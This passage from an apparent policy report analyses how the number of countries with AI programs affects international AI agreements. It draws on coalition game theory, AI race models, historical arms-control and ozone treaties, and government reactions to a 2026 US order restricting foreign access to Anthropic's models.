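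Real treaties are much larger than that. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives an average of 25 countries for international environmental agreements. Economists have offered many explanations, including sanctions on outsiders, payments to reluctant members and links to trade. Harstad's own explanation is treaty length. If one country stays out, the others can sign for a short period and wait for it to join. Members invest less when they expect to bargain again soon, which also hurts the country that stayed out and so makes staying out less attractive. Large treaties may also be shallow, because less demanding commitments attract more members. In that case, the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much each one is giving up.

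The number three also depends on the form of the payoff. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) used a different payoff and found that the largest group able to sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

The assumption that states are identical fits AI worst. Restraint by the United States would slow the frontier far more than restraint by Switzerland, so a treaty between the few biggest developers could address most of the problem no matter how many small programs stayed outside. The derivation is more worrying if there are eight or nine programs of similar strength.

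### When one holdout can ruin everything

In Barrett's model, a country outside the agreement only reduces its benefit, but a single outsider to an AI agreement might destroy the benefit by building the system that everyone else agreed not to build. Scher and colleagues list countries outside the agreement and secret programs run by member states among the ways their proposed treaty could fail.

Suppose each state gains B if every state restrains itself and nothing otherwise, and gives up C, which is less than B, by restraining itself. A state that leaves a treaty that includes every state then loses the whole benefit, because the treaty works only if all of them restrain themselves. No state gains from free-riding, so a treaty among any number of states can be stable.

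The difficulty becomes one of trust. If each government believes that each of the others will comply with probability p, independently, then restraint is worthwhile only if

p^(N − 1) × B > C

When the benefit is twice the cost, a government in a two-party deal must be more than 50% confident that its partner will comply. With three parties it needs 71% confidence in each of the others, and with nine it needs 92%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each settle for a rabbit because they doubt one another. Oye's point about reputation applies here, since hunters who expect to hunt together again have a reason to be reliable.

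All of this assumes that every state would rather have the treaty than win the race. A government that expected to win, or that doubted the danger, would break the agreement for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include such a government. Even a government that wants the treaty can demand better terms by threatening to leave, because the others lose all the treaty's benefits if it does. If all nine parties can make that threat, they can't all get the terms they demand.

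A catastrophe with a known threshold works in a similar way. Suppose every state suffers a loss X if total restraint falls below a level T that everybody knows. If each of N states contributes T/N, any state that cuts back causes the catastrophe, so each contributes as long as X is larger than the cost it would save. That cost is c(T/N)²/2, which falls as N grows, so extra parties help here by sharing a fixed burden.

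Uncertainty about the threshold undoes this. If T is equally likely to lie anywhere between a low value L and a high value H, each extra unit of restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/(H − L). Each unit is therefore worth X/(H − L) to each state, however much the others have done. This benefit is constant, like b in Barrett's payoff, so the limit of three members applies again within that range. AI is probably closer to this case, since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

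Work on AI races has found a similar split between free-riding and trust, mostly with two players. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race when the shared risk of disaster is low, and either racing or mutual pacing can persist when it is intermediate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a simple game in which each player is always safe or always unsafe. If the risk from unsafe development is below about 52%, both end up unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe, so the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other.

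Shared danger doesn't help if a player thinks its rival will go ahead regardless, which is the case where p is close to zero in the trust condition above. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loss from a disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares its options, so even a huge loss may not deter anyone. The paper extends this argument to races with more players, including smaller states.

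### What an added party can bring

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argues that negotiators can add parties on purpose, and that doing so can create a zone of possible agreement where none existed, but can also shrink or destroy an existing one.

In one of Sebenius's examples, an owner is selling a business whose future value is uncertain. The owner dislikes risk and will accept somewhat less than the expected value in return for certainty. If the only buyer dislikes risk even more, the buyer's highest offer is below the owner's lowest price, and there is no deal. But if the buyer brings in partners who split the business equally, each carries a small part of the risk and together they will pay more.

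Suppose the business is worth $100 million on average. The owner would take $90 million for certain, but a single buyer would pay at most $84 million. The total discount that buyers demand for risk halves each time their number doubles. Two partners would want a discount of $8 million instead of $16 million and could pay up to $92 million, and four could pay up to $96 million. Adding partners makes a deal possible, even though the business and everyone's attitude to risk stay the same.

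The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement may be the cost of checking compliance. In Gan's model of a pause, the agreement holds as long as each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In the starting example, both sides would support an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a third country paid for half of the inspections, its help could outweigh the difficulty of adding another party. It might also guarantee something that neither rival would accept from the other, or offer trade concessions to whichever side gained less. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets, which a third party's money would not remove.

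Sebenius warns that extra complexity and unforeseen links between issues can spoil attempts to help a deal by adding parties. An invited party also differs from one that can't be ignored. The buyer's partners join because they bring money, but a government that starts an AI program may become a necessary party whether or not it brings anything. Governments can also offer money, guarantees and trade concessions without having a program. Sebenius's argument therefore supports inviting rich or trusted countries more strongly than it supports creating more national laboratories. The exception is a country whose restraint is valuable to the others because it could otherwise have exceeded the limit.

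### More teams in the race

New programs may also make the race itself more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. The parameter e measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

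If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster when every team plays its best response is

1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams are also always worse when everyone knows everyone's capability. When teams know only their own, the effect can reverse. For e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, with μ = 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5%. In that setting only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

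The teams in this model can't negotiate, inspect each other or agree to stop, so the model can't show how the number of teams affects the chance of a deal. It describes what happens without one, and a worse outcome without a deal gives everyone more reason to want one. The model also gives every team an equal chance of drawing the top capability, whereas some national programs train at a tenth or a hundredth of the scale of the leaders.

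In a newer model, both the gain from an agreement and the temptation to break it grow with the number of laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies laboratories in one country that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the calibrated scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. A common rule on research spending would lower it to 6% in each case, so the rule is worth more when there are more laboratories. But each laboratory then also has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, so it gains more by speeding up while the others hold back.

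These figures are based on the assumptions that each new laboratory has as much compute and the same technology as the existing ones, and that the danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds a fixed danger, adding laboratories beyond the third doesn't necessarily intensify the race, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories. The catastrophe probabilities depend on a scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

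This concern seems to have influenced some people's views on European AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht reports that AI safety advocates have largely hesitated to support European computing projects and frontier models because doing so "might create another party to the AI race". Leicht thinks this is a bad reason, and that the poor economics of such projects would be a better one. He is arguing against the view and names no organization that holds it, so his essay is weak evidence of how common the hesitation is. The race models support the hesitation only if a European laboratory has a realistic chance of winning, or of getting close enough that the leaders cut corners to stay ahead of it.

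## What happened to earlier treaties as more countries acquired the technology?

Governments have tried to limit other technologies while more countries were acquiring them. Four examples are the ban on nuclear tests, a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material, the limits on American and Russian warheads, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The relevant facts in each case are how many countries had the technology, which governments could block an agreement and by what rule, what the newest possessors wanted, and what governments finally agreed. The first three cases concern nuclear weapons and involve many of the same governments, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

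### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

When negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, five states had declared nuclear arsenals: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan could build nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all states except those five agree not to acquire them. North Korea has since become the ninth country with nuclear weapons.

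The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, but it takes legal effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 35 that have done so. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but didn't ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States. Any one of these nine can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it, however many other states do. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it isn't one of the 44, so the number of required ratifications still missing didn't change.

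*Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks for UNIDIR, describes how the negotiators ended up with this rule even though most had wanted something more flexible. Everyone knew that the ban was really about eight states: the five declared nuclear powers and the three states outside the NPT. China, Russia and Britain insisted that all eight ratify before the treaty bound anyone. But the drafters couldn't name the eight. Egypt and other Arab states rejected anything that seemed to legitimize Israel's arsenal, Japan and South Africa feared creating a new class of semi-official nuclear powers, and India and Israel objected to being singled out.

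The drafters therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would cover all eight. They first tried the 37 states that hosted certain monitoring stations, but India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. They then chose the states that had a nuclear reactor and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that hosted the talks. That produced the 44. It also gave a veto to Egypt, Iran and North Korea, which were not among the eight and had already promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. All three are among today's nine. The drafters understood that the criterion gave countries this leverage, because they worded it to keep Iraq off the list and deny Saddam Hussein a veto.

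Several proposals would have softened the rule. Australia suggested letting each ratifying state waive the condition for itself. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed that 75 ratifications would be enough after five years, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference to decide. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected Ramaker's plan. In August 1996, India offered to accept a rule of any 65 ratifications, the number in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The others wouldn't reopen the text for India, although they reopened it that same month to satisfy China about inspections. India then blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify it.

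Russia might have joined without the strict rule. According to UNIDIR, a former US official recalled a memo in which Moscow suggested that the five declared nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves if the talks stalled. Few negotiators in Geneva knew about the memo.

A different entry rule would still have left most nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. All nine possessors are on the list of 44, and seven of them have not ratified. Of the 35 listed states without nuclear weapons, only Egypt and Iran have not. The United States had preferred a rule requiring the five declared powers plus some number of others, but that would have failed too, because only Britain and France among the five are ratified members today. India's rule would have put the treaty in force long ago, but it would still bind only two possessors. The entry rule explains why the treaty has no legal force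 among the states that want it, but not why seven possessors won't accept it.

The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so for now nobody can use them to settle an accusation of secret testing. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and Russia of breaking its own moratorium (United States Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). Both governments deny testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

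Even so, the ban has had considerable practical effect. North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a full nuclear test this century. According to The Strategist's 2023 article *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, about 90% of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories were already running. A treaty that never becomes law can still establish a norm and a detection network if governments fund the network and countries with nuclear weapons have little wish to test.

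### Fissile material and the consensus rule

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. A ban on producing more of it would limit how many weapons any country could build, much like a cap on total chip holdings. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993, but there still isn't one.

The Conference on Disarmament, which is responsible for the negotiations, has 65 members and decides by consensus. According to The Strategist, this gives every member an effective veto over all substantive decisions. Members can also block negotiations from starting, because the Conference must first agree on a program of work, which expires with each year's session. In May 2009 the members finally agreed on a program that included talks on fissile material. Pakistan then objected to the practical decisions needed to carry it out, such as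 the schedule, until the session ended. In 2010 Pakistan refused to renew the mandate.

Pakistan objected to the usual proposal because it would ban future production but leave existing stocks alone, and India had more material. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, also exempted India from a ban on nuclear trade. India could now import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. Pakistan had no such exemption and wanted a treaty that covered existing stocks as well. Each year without talks also gave Pakistan another year of production.

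The older possessors had much less at stake in the production ban they were proposing. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already announced that they had stopped producing material for weapons, and most analysts believed that China had stopped too.

Pakistan was not responsible for the whole delay. Before 2009, China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which Washington refused, and for several years the United States opposed including verification in the treaty. A majority vote probably would not have solved the problem. Governments could finish a fissile material treaty outside the Conference, as they did with the landmine treaty, but India would be unlikely to stop production while Pakistan continued. An effective treaty therefore needed Pakistan's participation whatever the voting rule. The consensus rule let Pakistan prevent negotiations when it would otherwise have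 had to refuse a finished treaty in public.

### Warhead limits after New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's forces. Only two governments had to agree to it. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either arsenal.

CISAC's *What comes after New START?* notes that President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but not its inspections, for another year. Trump first called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China (quoted in Kimball (2026), *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Two days later, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply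 inappropriate in 2026".

Nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2010 and nine have them now, but one of the smaller arsenals has grown. China had around 240 warheads when New START was signed and about 620 in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. DiNanno expects more than 1,000 by 2030. No legal rule made China a necessary party. The United States decided that it was one, but not very consistently. In January, Trump had told *The New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

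China declined to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. Zhang's *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to the demand because the arsenals are on completely different scales. By Kristensen and Korda's estimates, the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, Russia about 4,400, and China roughly a sixth of the American number. In its *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the two largest arsenals should shrink first to create the conditions for others to join.

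Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. A common ceiling at New START's level would hardly restrict China, which Kristensen and Korda estimate had deployed perhaps 34 warheads at most in January 2026. Inspections may worry China more. A country with a small arsenal relies partly on its rivals not knowing where the weapons are, and China insists in its statement that transparency measures should be voluntary and shouldn't be the same for every country. Similarly, a government whose AI developers train far below a compute cap might still refuse an agreement because it doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centers.

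The US push to include China also led to calls to include others. Russia's ambassador in Geneva said that Moscow would join wider talks only if Britain and France took part (Naharnet, *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*, 2026). That would increase the number of governments from two to five, and the number of pairs of governments from one to ten. The demand may be tactical, but it shows how adding one country can be used to justify adding others.

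Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their four-point declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other points cover UN reform, fuel production and the International Criminal Court. As Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, the declaration contains no nuclear reductions and no timetable for negotiations.

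Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts before it will talk, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If that account is accurate, China has made a specific offer. The cut would remove more than half of the usable American stockpile, but it would still leave the United States with nearly three times as many warheads as China has now. Trump called it "a hard thing". Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

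### The ozone treaty and its fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, when a few industrial countries made most of the world's supply, about two dozen governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs within roughly a decade.

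To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, but no specific country had to ratify. It took effect in January 1989 without India or China. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and developing countries with low consumption per person got ten extra years to comply.

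India and China still used few CFCs, but both expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. Using CFCs in all those refrigerators could have undone much of the treaty's benefit. The two countries argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' "incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new chemical. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if more countries joined, mainly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. At the same meeting, the parties tightened the treaty from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. Every UN member state eventually ratified it, and the world has eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals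 it originally covered.

Payments worked in the ozone case because the countries differed. Rich countries cared more about the problem and had more money, and a new factory in India could switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals cheaply, so a transfer could leave both sides better off than if India had stayed out. Payments would do little good in Barrett's coalition model, where all states are identical. Every member of a coalition too large to hold together on its own would need the same payment to stay, and nobody would be left to provide it.

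Both governments had asked for money and joined within two years of getting it, which is good evidence that the fund mattered. But restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty were also starting to take effect in those years, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. The timing isn't enough to tell whether the fund would have worked without the threat of losing trade.

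An AI fund would have to pay for something more expensive than the ozone fund did. Ottawa's commitment to Cohere alone, up to C$240 million, is close to the ozone fund's entire first budget, unadjusted for inflation. Refrigerators also still work with a different chemical, whereas a country that stopped training large models would lose the capability it was paying for, unless someone else offered dependable access to theirs.

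### Does arms control only work between equals?

*The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a newspaper column (Mahmood, 2026), applies this claim to AI. It argues that past strategic arms treaties worked because they regulated power between equals, and reports that some in Washington want to extend the American lead to two years before negotiating with Beijing. China's refusal to join nuclear talks fits the claim. If the claim is right, national AI programs are a serious obstacle to agreements, because most are far behind the leaders.

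The column, however, allows an exception for a weaker state that accepts a disadvantage because it can't win the competition. That exception covers almost any treaty between unequal states, so it is hard to see what could refute the combined claim. The evidence also comes from a single relationship, since SALT II, START and New START, which set identical limits, were all agreements between Washington and Moscow. Even in that relationship, the 1972 SALT I agreement froze the two sides' missile launchers at unequal numbers.

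Treaties with more members have often included unequal states. Britain joined the partial test ban of 1963 with a far smaller arsenal than the United States or the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five members to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all the others. Britain and France accepted the comprehensive test ban although the United States had conducted many more tests than either. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries later deadlines and had richer countries help pay their costs.

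Unequal states rarely accept identical numerical limits on something they both see as vital to their security, but they do accept bans, different schedules and compensation. A uniform compute cap would therefore be easiest to agree on between countries of similar strength, while a country with a weaker program might want a higher ceiling, a later deadline or something in return.

### Numbers or rules?

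| Case | Possessors | Whose refusal could stop it | What newer possessors wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 8 in 1996, counting Israel; 9 now | Any of 44 listed states, under the entry rule | India: a rule that didn't depend on it, and a disarmament timetable | Text adopted in 1996, not in force |
| Fissile material | 9 | Any of 65 members, under the consensus rule | Pakistan: a treaty that counts existing stocks | No treaty |
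| After New START | 9, with 3 in the proposed talks | Russia and the United States; China because Washington insists | China: large American and Russian cuts first | A promise of dialogue |
| Ozone | A few large producers in 1987, more later | No named state | India and China: money and technology | In force since 1989, later tightened |

The table links failed agreements to having many possessors with vetoes, but its four cases can't separate the effect of having nine possessors from the effect of having several hostile pairs among them. Countries usually acquired the bomb because a rival had it. The Soviet Union followed the United States, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India, so the number of hostile pairs grew along with the number of possessors.

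Britain and France are both nuclear-armed but not rivals, and they ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the same day in 1998. Seven nuclear-armed states with sharper rivalries have held out. In the ozone case, the treaty became stricter even as the number of producers grew, and India and China weren't competing with each other over CFCs. Both cases suggest that rivalry hinders agreement more than the number of countries does. If so, French, Canadian, Japanese and South Korean AI programs should be easier to include than an equal number of programs belonging to adversaries. France is an awkward example, though, because it refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and stayed out of the NPT until 1992.

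The NPT could take effect in 1970 without France and China, which joined 22 years later, because it required ratification by only three named states, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 others. If it had required all five nuclear powers to ratify, it would have had no legal force for two decades. UNIDIR argues that states outside a working treaty tend to move gradually toward its norms, and that Russia ignored this experience when it insisted on the strict rule for the test ban. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, however, so bringing a treaty into force early doesn't persuade every state to join.

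The ozone rule could be adapted to AI by counting shares of computing power instead of naming countries. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and all other countries 10%. A two-thirds threshold would be useless because the United States could meet it alone. If the treaty instead required parties with 88% of the total, both the United States and China would have to ratify, because the other parties could reach only 85% without China and 25% without the United States. Together the two have 90%, so no other government could block the treaty.

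Any threshold between 85% and 90% requires both leading governments without requiring any of the others. This range is five percentage points wide because China's share exceeds the combined share of all the other countries by that amount. If the other programs together overtook China, no threshold could require both leading governments without also requiring some of the others. A single small program would still have no veto, unlike each of the 44 countries that must ratify the test ban. However, no entry rule can stop a capable country outside the agreement from defeating it.

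## Do countries build AI so that a future limit cannot freeze them out?

The prospect of an agreement might itself push countries to become capable of defeating it. The argument has four steps:

1. A limit on AI development fixes today's ranking, because the countries that lead when it begins keep their lead.
2. Governments that are behind expect this.
3. They therefore build before the limit arrives.
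4. So serious talk of a treaty produces more programs, and every program makes the treaty harder to conclude.

Expecting a freeze isn't enough to make early building worthwhile, though. A government could use foreign models for now and start its own program only if it lost access to them. Suppose a program costs 10. A government that waits and builds after losing access pays 15, because it has to manage without good models for a while. If a freeze has arrived by then, it can't build at all, and losing access costs it 60. Let p be the chance that it loses access and q the chance that a freeze comes first. Waiting has an expected cost of

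p × [15(1 − q) + 60q]

and building now costs 10. If p is 30%, the government should build now when q is above about 41%. If p is below about 17%, it should wait even if a freeze is certain. If p is above about 67%, it should build even if there will never be a treaty. So the prospect of a treaty changes the decision only for governments that are moderately worried about losing access. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a freeze exempts existing programs and that a national model fully replaces a foreign one, both of which favor building early.

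### Battleships at 5:5:3

In November 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building for ten years, scrap dozens of ships and size their fleets according to "existing strength". The treaty they signed in February 1922 would eventually limit Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

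Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its naval planners thought 70%, but not 60%, was enough to win a defensive war in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%, so Hughes refused to offer more. In return, the three governments agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made an American attack on Japan harder.

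They also argued about which ships counted as existing. Japan had put the battleship *Mutsu* into service less than three weeks before the conference, but Hughes's plan listed it as unfinished and due for scrapping. Japan refused and kept the ship. To compensate, the Americans completed two battleships they would otherwise have scrapped, and the British built two new ones. If an AI treaty limited each country to the chips it already held, governments would have the same reason to install their chips before the count.

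Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought the United States could outbuild Japan by much more than five to three. The navy was already taking nearly a third of Japan's budget. The treaty was better for Japan than an unlimited race, but many naval officers wanted equality and saw the ratio as an insult. A 1930 treaty in London extended the limits to smaller warships and gave Japan somewhat better terms, with a ratio of about 70% overall and parity in submarines. The naval staff was still furious, and that November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. They refused, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, whose limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

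Resentment of the ratio helped end the system, but Japan might have left a treaty with equal limits too, since it had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and was preparing for a larger war in Asia. The limits lasted for more than a decade. They constrained Japan and stopped an American building program that would probably have produced the world's largest navy. This counts against Mahmood's claim that arms control works only between equals, although the claim's exception for a state that can't win the competition covers Japan.

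The naval case supports the claim that a limit can lock in a ranking, and *Mutsu* shows the value of finishing a ship before the count. But the United States adopted its building plan in 1916 and Japan adopted its own in 1920, before anyone called a conference, so the case doesn't show that the prospect of a treaty leads countries to start programs.

### India's objection to the nuclear treaties

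The NPT recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested in October 1964. India had an advanced nuclear industry but had never tested, so it could join only by agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. During the negotiations it had asked that the countries with weapons also be required to disarm. It considered the final text far too weak on this and refused to sign. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device and called the test a peaceful explosion.

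When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, India took this as a sign that the five recognized nuclear powers meant to keep their weapons for good. In the test ban talks, India also objected that the text prohibited explosions but allowed computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The United States had tested more than a thousand times and could use what it had learned to keep improving its weapons, while India had tested once. The same objection applies to a cap on AI training runs, because the leading laboratories would keep the methods, data and staff from their earlier runs.

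The approaching ban did affect when countries tested. In June 1995 France announced a last series of tests before signing, and it carried out six. China's last test came in July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. In late 1995 India prepared to test but held off after American satellites spotted the work and Washington objected. It refused to sign the treaty in 1996 and exploded five devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

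France and China already had the bomb, however, and India had other reasons to test. In a letter to President Clinton, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee cited China's weapons and its help to Pakistan. Vajpayee's party had campaigned on going nuclear and had taken office only two months before the tests. The ban's entry-into-force rule put pressure on India, but India could refuse to sign. The treaties probably influenced when India tested and how it justified the tests, but India probably wanted the bomb mainly because of its neighbors.

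Most countries that faced the same freeze didn't build nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons research and joined the NPT. Brazil called the treaty discriminatory for decades and ran a secret nuclear program, but joined in September 1998, four months after India's tests. More than 180 states now belong to the treaty without nuclear weapons. Many of them had a nuclear-armed ally or no nuclear-armed rival. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and no ally had promised to defend it with nuclear weapons. India's case suggests that a freeze is most likely to fail with governments that feel threatened and can't rely on another country's protection.

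### The cut-off of June 2026

A country without strong AI models needs a reliable supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

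The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed that officials had seen a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It thought the jailbreak it had reviewed was too narrow to justify recalling the models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

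In late June the government let more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and it later dropped that restriction too.

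AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) had already warned that middle powers control neither the computing power nor the models they rely on, so their access depends on American and Chinese policy. After June, governments had an actual case to plan around.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Fortune (2026). French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology because it couldn't depend only on its partners' goodwill. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, adds that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace the American software firm Palantir. In South Korea, experts urged the government to hedge by building part of a capability, to keep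 the option open in case foreign access or rules turn against the country. They recommended that it develop a Korean foundation model and use the country's position in the chip supply chain, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026).

Many of the same governments also asked for access. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Newsday, 2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit it was in both sides'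 interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

India responded differently than it had to the NPT. The government was already seeking access to Mythos before the order, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. Some industry leaders now wanted Indian frontier models, while others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, thought India should concentrate on applications, Outlook Business reported.

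### Are governments afraid of a cap?

A government that fears losing access to AI should be willing to accept a reliable guarantee of access instead of building its own models. One that fears a cap should care more about what the treaty would let it build. One that wants models in its own language or jobs for its engineers will build either way.

By this test, the June statements were mostly about access. The leaders objected to an American export control, and none of them cited a future limit as a reason to build AI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised defense, saying that the most capable models were determining who wins in drone warfare and cyber security (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

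The largest European plan can't have been a response to the order, because the European Commission published it nine days earlier, on 3 June. The plan, a technology sovereignty package, includes a proposal to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. After the order, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, used the episode to press for faster adoption, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The order strengthened the case for programs that already had industrial reasons. The Emirati, Japanese and South Korean programs also predate the order, as all three began before 2026.

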